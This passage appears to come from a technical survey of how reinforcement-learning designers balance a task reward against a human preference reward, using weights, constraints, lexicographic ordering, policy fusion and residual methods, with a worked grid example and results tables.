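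Muslimani and colleagues also developed a version of the coefficient that a program can optimise directly. Reward models trained with it matched or outperformed those trained with the usual Bradley-Terry method on Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, and produced more distinct driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. However, retuning the weights doesn't always fix a poor reward function. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), where a language model wrote the reward functions, retuning fixed one poor function but was not enough to fix another.

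Liu, Kong and Zhang, in *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration*, also have a language model write several simple rewards, then fit the rewards' weights to people's comparisons. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, which makes them easy to inspect. When the weights change, an extra term in the training update moves the agent's current policy along the Pareto front, in a direction that should avoid harming any single objective, so training doesn't have to start again.

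This method closely matched the success rate of an expert-designed reward on two robot tasks and did better on a third, opening a cabinet door. It depends on a path of good policies to follow. On the grid, the best policy jumps from the direct route to circling, so the method would presumably find no useful policies in between.

The best weight also depends on how the reward model learned the preference. Nayak and colleagues asked people which of two robot paths they preferred and why, with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". Some of their reward models learned to predict these reasons as well as the choices. Some were trained with regularisation, a penalty for large or rapidly changing rewards. The researchers normalised each model's output and added it to the task reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

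| How the model learned | Success at 0.1 | Success at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices, regularised | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| Choices and reasons, regularised | 78.3% | 73.3% |

The full method was best at a weight of 0.1, but regularisation without reasons was best at 0.2. With choices alone, doubling the weight brought no improvement, and annotators who did not know which policy was which picked the resulting policy's paths 23% of the time, down from 33%. The samples were small, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Still, a designer who picks a reward model at one weight and then changes the weight may end up with the wrong model.

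### Keeping several policies

A designer can also postpone choosing the weight by training several policies and letting the user pick one. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for people who disagree. Each person, or "teacher", compares pairs of clips, and the program learns a separate reward model for each teacher. It then trains six policies, each on a different weighting of the teachers, and adjusts the weightings during training to spread the policies along the Pareto front.

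Most of the tests used programs to simulate two teachers with conflicting preferences, such as a fast gait and an energy-saving one. LEMUR came closest to matching an agent given the true rewards. Agents that pooled the teachers' answers, or averaged the rewards learned from each teacher, made almost no progress. The usual budget was 3,900 comparisons per teacher, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. In a small trial with human teachers, two of the researchers gave 200 answers each in under half an hour.

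The main scores count only the policy in the set that serves each teacher best, so a set could score well with one policy for each teacher and no good compromise. A separate measure of how much of the front the policies cover partly addresses this. On that measure, LEMUR clearly beat its closest rival in one of four environments and was about level in the other three. LEMUR's standard version also relies on weighted sums, so on the grid with the (4,2) checkpoint, the user would have to choose between the direct route and circling.

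In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose that the agent itself should switch between stored policies when a user's expression or tone suggests that something is wrong. They have not tested this, and they note that the user has to experience the wrong behaviour before the agent can correct it.

People can also decline to trade one objective for another. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two clips are incomparable because each is better in its own way. Earlier methods usually discard such answers, but this one uses them to help learn a separate reward for each objective. A designer still has to decide between the objectives later, but that choice is not hidden in the learned reward.

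### An order for tuning

The order of the steps matters, because some choices change the meaning of λ and would undo earlier tuning.

1. Write down a few complete trips, including the one the person wants and the failure you fear. Work out the task and preference values of each. If the wanted trip lies below the line between two others, change the preference term, for example by adding a flag, because no weight will select that trip.

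2. Fix the discount factor and the scale of both rewards. For the (4,2) checkpoint, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the switching weight from 0.154 to 0.0195, so a weight tuned earlier would be worthless.

3. Train one agent on the task alone and one on the preference alone. They show what each objective can achieve, and whether the preference on its own already leads to circling.

4. Start with a small weight and increase it in large steps. Wu and colleagues plan to use 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Penalties need particular care early in training. The designers of a snake-like robot, described in *Adaptive Undulatory Locomotion of Snake-like Robots in Dynamic Viscous Environments* (2026), kept the weights on joint speed and work very low, because a beginner that hardly moves earns little for speed and may learn to lie still. A weight can be too low as well. In simulated arm movements, *Demystifying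 Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found that effort weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success, while those below 0.2 could leave the agent with poor movements.

5. If behaviour jumps between two neighbouring weights, try a few values in between. If the wanted behaviour does not appear there either, go back to the first step.

6. Choose the weight by results that are not part of the training reward, such as the share of trips that reach the goal and the number of visits on each. The total reward is no guide, since it changes with λ. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends tracking each part of the reward separately as well.

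7. Adjust the learning settings together with the weight, as *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) does, using a separate measure of task success. A weight that fails with one learning rate may work with another. Repeat the last few candidates with several random seeds, because near a switching point small differences in training can decide whether the agent finishes or circles.

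## Setting limits and priorities instead of weights

A person can more easily say "visit the checkpoint on every trip" or "reach the goal at least 99% of the time" than choose a value of λ. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer turns a statement like these into a limit on one objective, and the agent maximises the other objective among the policies that meet the limit.

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it can be to get the same behaviour from weights. Their agent had to cross an arena to reach a goal. On the way, it had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, many weights worked. With the marker and lava requirements, 2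 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and did the task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

### A weight that adjusts itself

Suppose the preference has to reach at least a level d. If J_task and J_pref are the expected returns of a policy π on the two objectives, the problem is:

maximise J_task(π) subject to J_pref(π) ≥ d

Most methods combine the two parts in a formula called the *Lagrangian*:

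L(π, λ) = J_task(π) + λ(J_pref(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here λ is called a *multiplier*. It is still a preference weight, but training sets its value. The agent improves its policy for the current λ, and then the program updates λ with a small step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(d − J_pref(π)))

λ rises while the preference is below d and falls once the preference exceeds d, though never below zero. For something the agent should avoid, the limit is a budget, and λ rises while the agent is over it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the limit.

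For any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the agent maximises the same weighted sum as before. The method saves the designer from searching for a weight, but at any moment the agent can only learn behaviour that some weight would produce.

### Which objective gets the limit

A limit suits a person who knows how fully the agent must satisfy a preference. In the example of the wall with a single gap, a large penalty on entering the gap made the agent give up its goal. A limit of one entry per trip lets the agent through without anyone having to choose the size of a penalty. The drawback is that the agent may be unable to do the task at all within the limits. When Roy and colleagues imposed five behavioural limits at once, their agent learned to respect all five but failed the navigation task entirely.

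They fixed this by adding a limit that required the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then met all the limits and completed the task. It learned fastest when the multiplier for this new limit could also raise the weight of the ordinary task reward, which gives feedback on progress before the agent reaches the goal.

A designer can also put the limit only on the task and let the agent maximise the preference. This suits a task that must meet a known standard, but the agent has no reason to exceed that standard if the preference would suffer. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train language models on school maths problems, with limits for correct answers and valid formatting and a reward for short answers. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 88.7% of problems correctly, using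 257 tokens (pieces of text) on average. GDPO, a method that adds up the separate signals without limits, produced answers half as long but got only 76.8% right.

### One visit on average

With the checkpoint at (4,2), no weight made the agent visit it once and then go to the goal. One visit has a discounted value of 0.590, so a designer might set the limit d to 0.590 and have the agent maximise the task return.

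| Plan | Expected discounted visits | Chance of at least one visit | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0 | 0% | 0.478 |
| One visit, then the goal | 0.590 | 100% | 0.314 |
| Circling forever | 3.108 | 100% | 0 |
| Circling in 19% of episodes, otherwise straight to the goal | 0.590 | 19% | 0.387 |

The last plan, the random mixture described earlier, is the best one under this limit. The preference dominates on 19% of trips and the task on the rest. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under a limit may have to be random, whereas an agent with a single reward can always do as well with a deterministic one.

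Putting the limit on the task doesn't help. If the agent maximises its checkpoint visits while keeping an average task value of 0.314, the best plan is to circle in 34% of episodes and go straight to the goal in the rest. Requiring a minimum share of trips to reach the goal doesn't help either, because in a 20-move episode, an agent that can see the remaining time can enter the checkpoint five times and still arrive on the final move.

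The solution is to limit the probability of at least one visit instead. If that probability must be 100%, every trip has to include a visit, so the agent can't make up for ignored checkpoints by circling on other trips. The 12-move route is the fastest one that includes a visit, so its task value of 0.314 is the best available. To learn this route, the agent needs a flag in its state that records whether it has made the visit. A limit of 90% would let the agent skip the checkpoint on one trip in ten, for a task value of 0.330.

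### Good averages and bad trips

The same problem arises with limits on expected harm. A language model can meet such a limit by giving very safe answers to some prompts and unsafe ones to others, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation."

*Saute RL* (2022) shows how widely safety costs can vary between episodes. In a simulated driving task, a standard method with a multiplier had a mean safety cost of 16.65 per episode during training, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 51 or more. The paper's method adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state, so the agent can take account of the safety cost it has already incurred in the episode. It had a mean cost of 0.22, and at least 99% of its episodes had zero cost. Its task score was 2.81, close to the standard method's 2.91.

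### Multipliers that oscillate or grow without end

On the grid, the limit on average visits also prevents the multiplier from settling. Suppose η is 0.05 and the agent learns the best policy for each new λ. While the agent goes straight to the goal, λ rises by 0.030 per update. When λ passes 0.154, the agent switches to circling and visits far more often than the limit requires, so the next update lowers λ by 0.126 and the agent returns to the direct route. In the long run, it circles 19% of the time. The average over training meets the limit, but a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one that either always circles or never visits.

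When the limit is on the probability of a visit, λ rises by 0.05 per update and passes the switching point of 0.164 on the fourth update. The agent then visits the checkpoint on every trip, so the shortfall is zero and λ stays at 0.20.

Multipliers can oscillate even when a suitable value exists. The usual update adds up past violations, so λ may still reflect old violations after the agent has corrected its behaviour. The agent breaks the limit if λ reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if λ reacts too strongly. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) added two terms to the update, one for the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. This reduced the oscillations and set a new best result on a standard set of safety tasks. However, the experiments in *Saute RL* found no significant difference between this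 update and the ordinary one, even after considerable tuning.

Some methods learn a separate multiplier for each state. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a person sometimes takes over from a robot, and the robot's policy must then stay close to the person's actions. The limit allows more deviation in states where the person's own actions vary more, so the robot doesn't have to copy an uncertain correction exactly. However, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using a neural network to set the multipliers makes oscillation worse. Its method adds an extra penalty that responds to violations immediately and trains the network to match a calculated target.

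If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing throughout training. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground. The multiplier became so large that learning broke down and the agent's performance collapsed. Scaling the weights of the task and all the limits to add up to 1 kept training stable. When the researchers replaced the impossible limit with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps, the agent could still learn. However, unmet limits then take weight away from the task, which is one reason Roy and colleagues added the success requirement.

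A large multiplier may also fail to work as intended. Girgis and colleagues use a training method that compares several attempts at the same problem and divides their scores by the spread within the group. If the method adds the objectives together before dividing, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights of the others. In a driving test, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, yet the car fell short of the required 99% and for a long time kept improving its progress along the route instead. Rescaling each objective separately before adding them raised road-keeping from 88.7% to 92.8% in ordinary driving scenes, which was still below the limit.

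Two limits may each be feasible alone but impossible to meet together. For example, an agent whose battery lasts 11 moves can visit the checkpoint or reach the goal, but doing both takes 12. Multipliers cannot determine which limit matters more, so someone has to rank them. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes a simple procedure that starts with the most important limit and adds the others in order of importance until no policy can meet them all.

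### Putting the objectives in order

*Lexicographic* methods rank the objectives from the start. The agent finds the policies that are best for the first objective, then chooses from these the one that is best for the second. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

When objectives are ranked in a strict order, a poor choice guarantees that one will dominate the other. If the preference comes first and every visit to the checkpoint counts, the agent can maximize the preference only by circling, so it never reaches the goal, even for a reward of a million. If the task comes first, only the direct route is optimal, so the preference has no effect on what the agent does.

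*Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) introduced thresholds to reinforcement learning with a version of an old philosophical puzzle. A hungry donkey stands between two plates of food. If it goes to one, someone may steal the other, so it guards both and starves. The paper's solution puts eating first but counts food only up to the amount the donkey needs to survive. All policies that keep the donkey alive then tie on the first objective, and it chooses the one among them that loses the fewest plates.

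On the grid, the designer can put the preference first and count at most one visit per trip. The route with one visit then ties with circling, and the task objective breaks the tie in favour of the route that reaches the goal. This needs no weight, and it works whatever the size of the goal reward. But the cap has to apply to each trip. If it applies to the expected number of visits, as the donkey's food limit does, an agent that is allowed to act randomly can again circle in 19% of episodes.

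*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses a tolerance instead of a fixed threshold. At each step, its value-based algorithm keeps the actions whose Q-value for the first objective is within τ of the best, then picks among them by the second objective. The designer doesn't need to know in advance what level is achievable, which helps when the aim is to be as safe as possible. The algorithm provably finds the right policy if τ is smaller than every difference between two actions' Q-values, but a designer usually can't know those differences in advance. For larger tolerances, the only guarantee is that the loss on each of the first two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 0.05 could in principle lead to a loss of 0.5, more than the whole value of the direct route.

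Their experiments ranked safety above the task. In a grid world with unsafe squares and occasional random moves, the value-based lexicographic agent was the safest but earned no task reward. Two other lexicographic agents, which learned their policies directly, were about as safe as most of the constrained agents and earned the most reward. At a simulated road junction, no method had far fewer collisions than an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic agents got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but a user who ranked safety first might disagree, because the agents improved mainly on the lower priority.

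### Why a threshold at every step can fail

Many thresholded methods also apply the priority order each time the agent chooses an action. In the version described in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), the agent keeps every action whose Q-value for the first objective reaches the threshold, or only the best action if none does. It then filters the remaining actions in the same way for the next objective. The paper notes that the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

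Suppose the task takes priority over the preference on the grid. The checkpoint is six moves from the goal, so a move into it always has a task Q-value of 0.9⁶ = 0.531, whether it is the first visit or the tenth. No single threshold can therefore produce exactly one visit. A threshold above 0.531 rules out even the first, while one below it permits every visit, and the agent circles forever because it could always still reach the goal in time.

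Tercan and Prabhu found the same dilemma in a maze where the agent's first priority was reaching the goal and its second was avoiding bad tiles. With discounting, only the final move had the full value of the goal, so the agent took the fastest route and ignored the tiles. Without discounting, every move kept the full value because the agent could always go to the goal later, so it never needed to go.

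The algorithm therefore adjusts the whole policy instead of filtering actions. It improves the first objective until it reaches its threshold, then improves the second while avoiding changes that would harm the first. It can solve the mazes that the step-by-step method cannot, but not reliably. When reaching the goal was the first objective, only 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes.

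*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach further. Its agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach two goals behind it, in that order of importance. Swapping the ranks of the two goals made the agent go round the other side of the obstacle and earn more reward from the goal that now ranked higher. But without a training schedule that gave each rank equal attention, the agent gathered most of its experience near the lower-ranked goal and ended up earning more reward there.

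### Learning a limit from examples

A person may recognise unsafe behaviour without being able to give it a cost. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with an agent that already does its task well and uses examples to make it safer, aiming to bring its average cost below a limit while keeping its task reward the same. The training data are 100 recorded episodes with low cost and high reward, and 20 with high cost. In the experiments, episodes were classed as safe or unsafe using known costs rather than human judgement.

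For each state in a safe episode, the program samples an alternative action from the current policy and treats the recorded action as the better one. In unsafe episodes, it treats the sampled action as better. Training then increases

Δ = log[π(a⁺|s) / π₀(a⁺|s)] − log[π(a⁻|s) / π₀(a⁻|s)]

where a⁺ is the better action, a⁻ the worse one, π the new policy and π₀ the original. If the new policy doubles the probability of the better action and halves that of the worse one, Δ is log 4, or about 1.39. A second term rewards the agent for imitating the safe episodes, which also keeps it close to behaviour that earns task reward.

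The researchers tested PREFINE on 12 simulated control tasks, with costs scaled so that anything below 1 was within the limit. The original agents exceeded the limit on every task, with an average cost of 5.65. PREFINE reduced the average to 0.36 and met the limit on 11 of the 12. In a timing test on one task, PREFINE took about 1.5 hours, while two rival methods took more than 10.

Verma and colleagues' results are mixed, although they describe task performance as maintained. A simulated ant kept its reward of 0.93 while its cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13. In a task where a ball has to run along a track, the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41. Across all 12 tasks, the average reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.87 to 0.65. CPQ, a rival method that penalises unsafe actions, averaged only 0.15.

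The imitation term prevents the preference from dominating. Removing it lowered costs even further, but task performance dropped sharply within the first 10,000 training steps. PREFINE has no multiplier that could restore the balance during training. The weight of the imitation term is fixed, and the researchers chose it by testing different values.

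## Adapting an already trained agent with a fixed balance

Weights and limits usually require the agent to train on both objectives. Often, though, the agent has already learned the task when a person asks for something different. The designer can then keep the task policy and change only how the agent uses it.

### Why designers avoid retraining

Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2021), in *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, worked on video games, whose designers keep changing the rules and characters. Training their main policy took about 66 hours, while training a small policy for one new behaviour took about 6. Retraining ten characters after one change would take about 660 hours, but a designer can instead combine a single small policy with all ten.

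Retraining can also fail. When Sestini and colleagues added a useful new object to their game, an agent trained from scratch on the original reward ignored it. In other cases the designer doesn't have the original reward function, only the finished policy.

### Rules for combining two policies

Policy fusion needs a rule for combining the probabilities of the task policy and the preference policy. Sestini and colleagues compared four rules, and Palattuparambil and colleagues added the geometric mean:

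- The *mixture* is the average of the two probabilities.
- The *product* multiplies them, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
- The *geometric mean* takes the square root of the product before rescaling.
- The *entropy threshold* follows the preference policy if its entropy is less than the task policy's plus a margin ε, and otherwise follows the task policy.
- The *entropy-weighted mixture* gives the task policy a weight of H and the preference policy a weight of 1 − H, where H is the preference policy's entropy.

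Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads probability over actions. For the last rule, entropy must range from 0, when the policy always picks the same action, to 1, when all actions are equally likely.

Suppose action A is best for the task, C is best for the preference, and B is acceptable to both.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Preference policy | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
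| Mixture | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Geometric mean | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Entropy-weighted mixture | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The mixture gives a good chance to any action that one policy strongly favours, even if the other almost rules it out. The product and the geometric mean favour the compromise, because a very low probability from either policy makes an action unlikely. The preference policy here has an entropy of 0.68 and the task policy 0.62, so the entropy threshold selects the task policy unless ε is above 0.06.

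In the first test by Sestini and colleagues, one policy had learned to collect red boxes in a simulated room and another to collect green balls. All four of their rules improved the combined score. The entropy-weighted mixture did best and matched an agent trained on both rewards. Its success makes sense for behaviours that matter only in some places. When there is no ball to collect, the ball policy gives similar probabilities to many actions, so its entropy is high and the mixture mostly follows the box policy.

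The same rule did best in DeepCrawl, a dungeon game with 19 possible actions. An agent that combined its main policy with two others, trained on demonstrations to pick up useful items, won over 70% of its fights against the original agent. When the added policy avoided items that the main policy had learned to collect, the plain mixture didn't work at all. The product achieved the new style but moved the agent far from its original behaviour.

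Low entropy means that a policy strongly favours one action, but it is weak evidence of how much the choice matters to the person. A preference policy that always favours returning to a checkpoint has low entropy near the checkpoint on every visit, so both entropy rules would keep giving it control there. Palattuparambil and colleagues restate the entropy-weighted rule with H set to the lower of the two policies' entropies. This gives a task policy zero weight when it puts all its probability on one action, which seems backwards.

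### The temperatures are a hidden weight

Palattuparambil and colleagues build both policies from Q-values using the Boltzmann distribution. If Q is the task's Q-value, Q′ the preference's, and T_task and T_pref are the two temperatures, then

π_task(a|s) ∝ e^(Q(s,a)/T_task) and π_pref(a|s) ∝ e^(Q′(s,a)/T_pref)

The *temperature* sets how sharply a policy favours its highest-valued action, and a very high one makes the policy nearly indifferent. Multiplying the two probabilities adds their exponents, and taking the square root halves the sum:

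π_fused(a|s) ∝ e^(½[Q(s,a)/T_task + Q′(s,a)/T_pref])

In all their experiments, the agent took the action with the highest fused probability. Multiplying the bracket by the positive number T_task doesn't change which action that is, so the agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + (T_task/T_pref) × Q′(s,a)

The ratio of the temperatures is therefore a preference weight, λ, and choosing temperatures by trial and error tunes it. The effect of λ depends on scale. If the person's scores doubled, Q′ would double, and T_pref would have to double too for the agent to behave as before.

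Palattuparambil and colleagues reject the product rule because combining two identical policies should return the same policy. If both give two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the geometric mean returns 0.7 and 0.3, but the product returns 0.84 and 0.16. This objection is fair for an agent that picks actions at random according to these probabilities. For an agent that always takes the most probable action, both rules choose the same action, because taking a square root never changes which number is largest. The objection therefore doesn't affect the results they report.

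They also prove that the fused policy's action probabilities stay within a bounded distance of the task policy's if the Q-values and temperatures are close. This limits the change in a single state, but a small change in one state can alter the agent's whole route. In the grid with the checkpoint at (4,1), suppose the temperatures are 0.4 for the task and 2.5 for the preference. At (4,0), counting only the moves up and right, the task policy moves up 41% of the time and the fused policy 51%. An agent that always takes the fused policy's likelier move therefore goes up to the checkpoint, and does so again every time it returns to (4,0).

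### Why the fused agent still circles

On the grid, the preference policy's Q-values depend only on the agent's cell, so a visit doesn't change them and the agent keeps making the same choice.

The preference's Q-value for moving up from (4,0) is 1/0.19 = 5.26, because the agent collects 1 on every second move forever. For moving right it is 4.26, because the agent could still turn back and start circling two moves later. Moving up is therefore exactly 1 better for the preference, but its task Q-value is 0.1385 lower, so the fused agent circles when the hidden weight is above 0.1385. An agent trained on the weighted sum switched at the same value.

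Below that value, fusion can still fail because Q is the value of a move if the agent follows the task policy afterwards, while Q′ is its value if the agent follows the preference policy, and the agent can't do both. In the cell next to the goal, entering the goal has Q = 1 and Q′ = 0. Stepping away has Q = 0.81, which requires the agent to come straight back, and Q′ = 3.84, which requires it to go and circle the checkpoint. With a hidden weight of 0.08, stepping away scores 0.81 + 0.08 × 3.84 = 1.12, compared with 1 for entering the goal, so the agent steps away. One cell further back, moving towards the goal scores highest again, so the agent returns.

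| Hidden weight | Agent trained on the weighted sum | Fused agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.050 | Goes straight to the goal | Goes straight to the goal |
| 0.050 to 0.1385 | Goes straight to the goal | Walks up to the goal and hovers beside it forever |
| Above 0.1385 | Circles the checkpoint | Circles the checkpoint |

A flag that limits the reward to the first visit helps, but less than it does in training. The fused agent needs a hidden weight above 0.729 to visit the checkpoint once and then finish, because at lower weights it passes the checkpoint as if it could always come back later. Between 0.26 and 0.729, it again hovers beside the goal without visiting the checkpoint or finishing. An agent trained on both objectives with the same flag behaves correctly at any weight above 0.1385.

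Palattuparambil and colleagues estimated Q′ with a network that has a memory, so its estimates could in principle change after a visit, but the scores used to train it rewarded repeat visits.

The tests on the navigation map used a task temperature of 0.4. Of the preference temperatures tried, 5 worked best across all three kinds of preference. The paper also reports results for a preference temperature of 1, which makes the preference policy sharper. The score is the share of 20-step episodes in which the agent reached the target.

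| Preference | T_pref | Hidden weight | Steps in preferred region | Steps in region to avoid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a region | 5 | 0.08 | 3.788 | – | 0.602 |
| Visit a region | 1 | 0.4 | 4.987 | – | 0.284 |
| Visit one, avoid another | 5 | 0.08 | 1.116 | 0.000 | 0.894 |
| Visit one, avoid another | 1 | 0.4 | 2.372 | 0.000 | 0.739 |
| Avoid a region | 5 | 0.08 | – | 0.005 | 1.000 |
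| Avoid a region | 1 | 0.4 | – | 0.000 | 0.974 |

Even at the better temperature, the agent meant to visit a region missed its target in four of every ten episodes. The researchers observed it returning to the region repeatedly. Static fusion still did much better than the equal mix of rewards, which never reached the target. For avoidance, static fusion worked almost perfectly at both temperatures, which is expected because this preference gives the agent nothing to collect.

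### Recovering the original reward from the policy

An agent that plans for both objectives together avoids the hovering, but planning seems to require the original reward, which the designer may not have. In *Residual Q-Learning*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2023) showed that a suitable policy already contains the information needed. The problem, which they call *policy customisation*, is to start from a trained policy and find the best policy for ωr + r_R, where r is the unknown original reward, ω is its weight, and r_R is a known reward for the new requirement.

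The method assumes that the original agent is an optimal *maximum-entropy* policy, meaning that it maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. Such a policy is a Boltzmann distribution over its own Q-values, with a temperature α equal to the weight of the bonus. Taking logarithms gives

α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the state. The Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

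α log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

if the action always leads to the same next state, and on average otherwise. The last two terms are a potential-based bonus with V as the potential. They leave the best policy unchanged, so α log π can stand in for the missing reward. The designer then trains an agent on

ωα log π(a|s) + r_R(s,a)

and gets the same policy as if the original reward had been known.

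On the grid, suppose a policy with a temperature of 0.4 moves up from (4,0) 0.707 times as often as it moves right. If we ignore the bonus for randomness, the agent loses 0.139 in task value by making the detour, since 0.4 × log 0.707 = −0.139. We couldn't calculate this loss from a policy that always moves right, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and every other move would seem to lose an infinite amount of task value.

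Residual Q-learning can also work with a *residual Q-function*, Q_R, the difference between the Q-values for the combined objective and those for the original task. The new policy is

π_new(a|s) ∝ e^([Q_R(s,a) + α log π(a|s)]/α_new)

with ω set to 1 and α_new as the new policy's temperature. This resembles fusion, since it also adds a preference value to the logarithm of the task policy. But the agent learns Q_R on the assumption that it will go on serving both objectives, whereas Q′ assumes that it will serve only the preference.

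In one demonstration, a car that had learned to park in a slot was given a new requirement to avoid touching the slot's boundaries. Li and colleagues report that the customised agent changed its whole path into the slot. A second car, which had learned to park by imitation, failed to stop inside the slot but succeeded once the boundary requirement was added.

### What the assumptions cost

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, extended the idea to policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of learning Q-values first. They tested their algorithm, Residual PPO, on simulated robots. Ant, a four-legged robot, had learned to run forwards and now also earned reward for moving sideways. Hopper, a one-legged robot, earned extra reward for height, and Half Cheetah received a penalty for bending one joint. The table compares the best of five training runs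 with the original policy and with an agent trained directly on both rewards.

| Robot | Policy | Original reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Original | 4,581 | 294 | 4,875 |
| Ant | Residual PPO | 1,341 | 4,227 | 5,568 |
| Ant | Trained on both | 3,543 | 2,642 | 6,185 |
| Half Cheetah | Original | 5,897 | −540 | 5,357 |
| Half Cheetah | Residual PPO | 5,845 | −356 | 5,488 |
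| Half Cheetah | Trained on both | 6,011 | −455 | 5,556 |
| Hopper | Original | 3,689 | 1,444 | 5,134 |
| Hopper | Residual PPO | 2,952 | 1,450 | 4,401 |
| Hopper | Trained on both | 3,669 | 1,474 | 5,143 |

The method worked well on Half Cheetah. On Hopper, it reduced the total reward below that of the original policy. On Ant, it raised the total, but the agent gave up 71% of its original reward, compared with 23% for the agent trained on both objectives. The added objective partially dominated the original one, well beyond what the combined reward required.

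In theory, the log π term should have a weight of 0.0001 for Ant when the two rewards count equally. Wang and colleagues used 0.01, 100 times that, and the agent still favoured moving sideways too much. With the theoretical weight, the original reward fell even further, to 369. They attribute this to the theory's assumptions, since real policies are neither exactly optimal nor exactly maximum-entropy.

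The prescribed weight corresponds to a very common form of fine-tuning, in which the agent maximises a new reward minus a penalty for diverging from its original policy. Under the assumptions above, this penalty makes the agent maximise the sum of the old and new rewards. People usually see the penalty only as a way to keep the agent from drifting too far from its original policy.

Even a perfect residual method would solve only the weighted-sum problem, so the designer would still have to choose the weight and use a flag to get a single visit.

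### Planning while the agent acts

The log π term can also guide an agent that plans its next moves at run time, with no further training of the policy. *Residual-MPPI*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), generates many random variations on the original policy's actions. A learned model of the environment predicts the outcome of each variation, and the planner favours those with the highest total of log π and the new reward.

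The researchers applied this to GT Sophy, a racing agent that had beaten the world's best players of Gran Turismo Sport. It often cut across the grass, which would be dangerous for a real car, so the new requirement was to stay on the track. They had access only to the agent's policy network.

| Agent | Lap time (seconds) | Steps off the track per lap |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy | 117.8 | 93.1 |
| With planning | 123.3 | 9.0 |
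| With planning, after updating the model | 122.9 | 4.4 |
| Retrained with residual Q-learning | 130.0 | 0.9 |

The agent with planning was about five seconds a lap slower but left the track far less often. It needed roughly 2,100 laps of data, most of them to train the model of the car's movement. The retrained agent needed over 80,000 laps and became very cautious.

The researchers also removed the log π term, leaving a planner that began with GT Sophy's actions but optimised only for staying on the track. This planner couldn't finish a lap. As they point out, a car can stay on the track by standing still. Starting from a good task policy was not enough to preserve task performance, because nothing in the planner's objective favoured driving well.

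### Learning the new reward from interventions

These methods need someone to write r_R. *MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) instead infers it from a person who watches the agent and takes over when it does something unwanted. Earlier methods of this kind try to learn everything the person cares about, including the task. MEReQ learns only how the person's reward differs from the agent's, then uses residual Q-learning to update the policy. It also treats the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as behaviour that the person found good enough.

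In one test, the original agent changed lanes freely on a motorway to make progress, and the person wanted it to stay in the rightmost lane. In another, a robot arm pushed a bottle to a target, and the person wanted it to push near the base. On both simulated tasks, MEReQ needed fewer corrections on average than the other methods to bring interventions below a set level. On the bottle task, a simulated expert earned an average reward of −115.9, compared with −140.5 for MEReQ and −157.5 for the next best method. A method that started from the same policy as MEReQ but inferred the whole reward earned −214.1. Experiments with real people gave similar results, but with only three trials per method.

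MEReQ needs a simulator and an initial maximum-entropy policy. It also assumes that the new reward is a weighted sum of features the designer has listed, so it can't learn a preference for a single visit unless the list includes a feature for first visits.

### Steering a game-playing agent with classifiers

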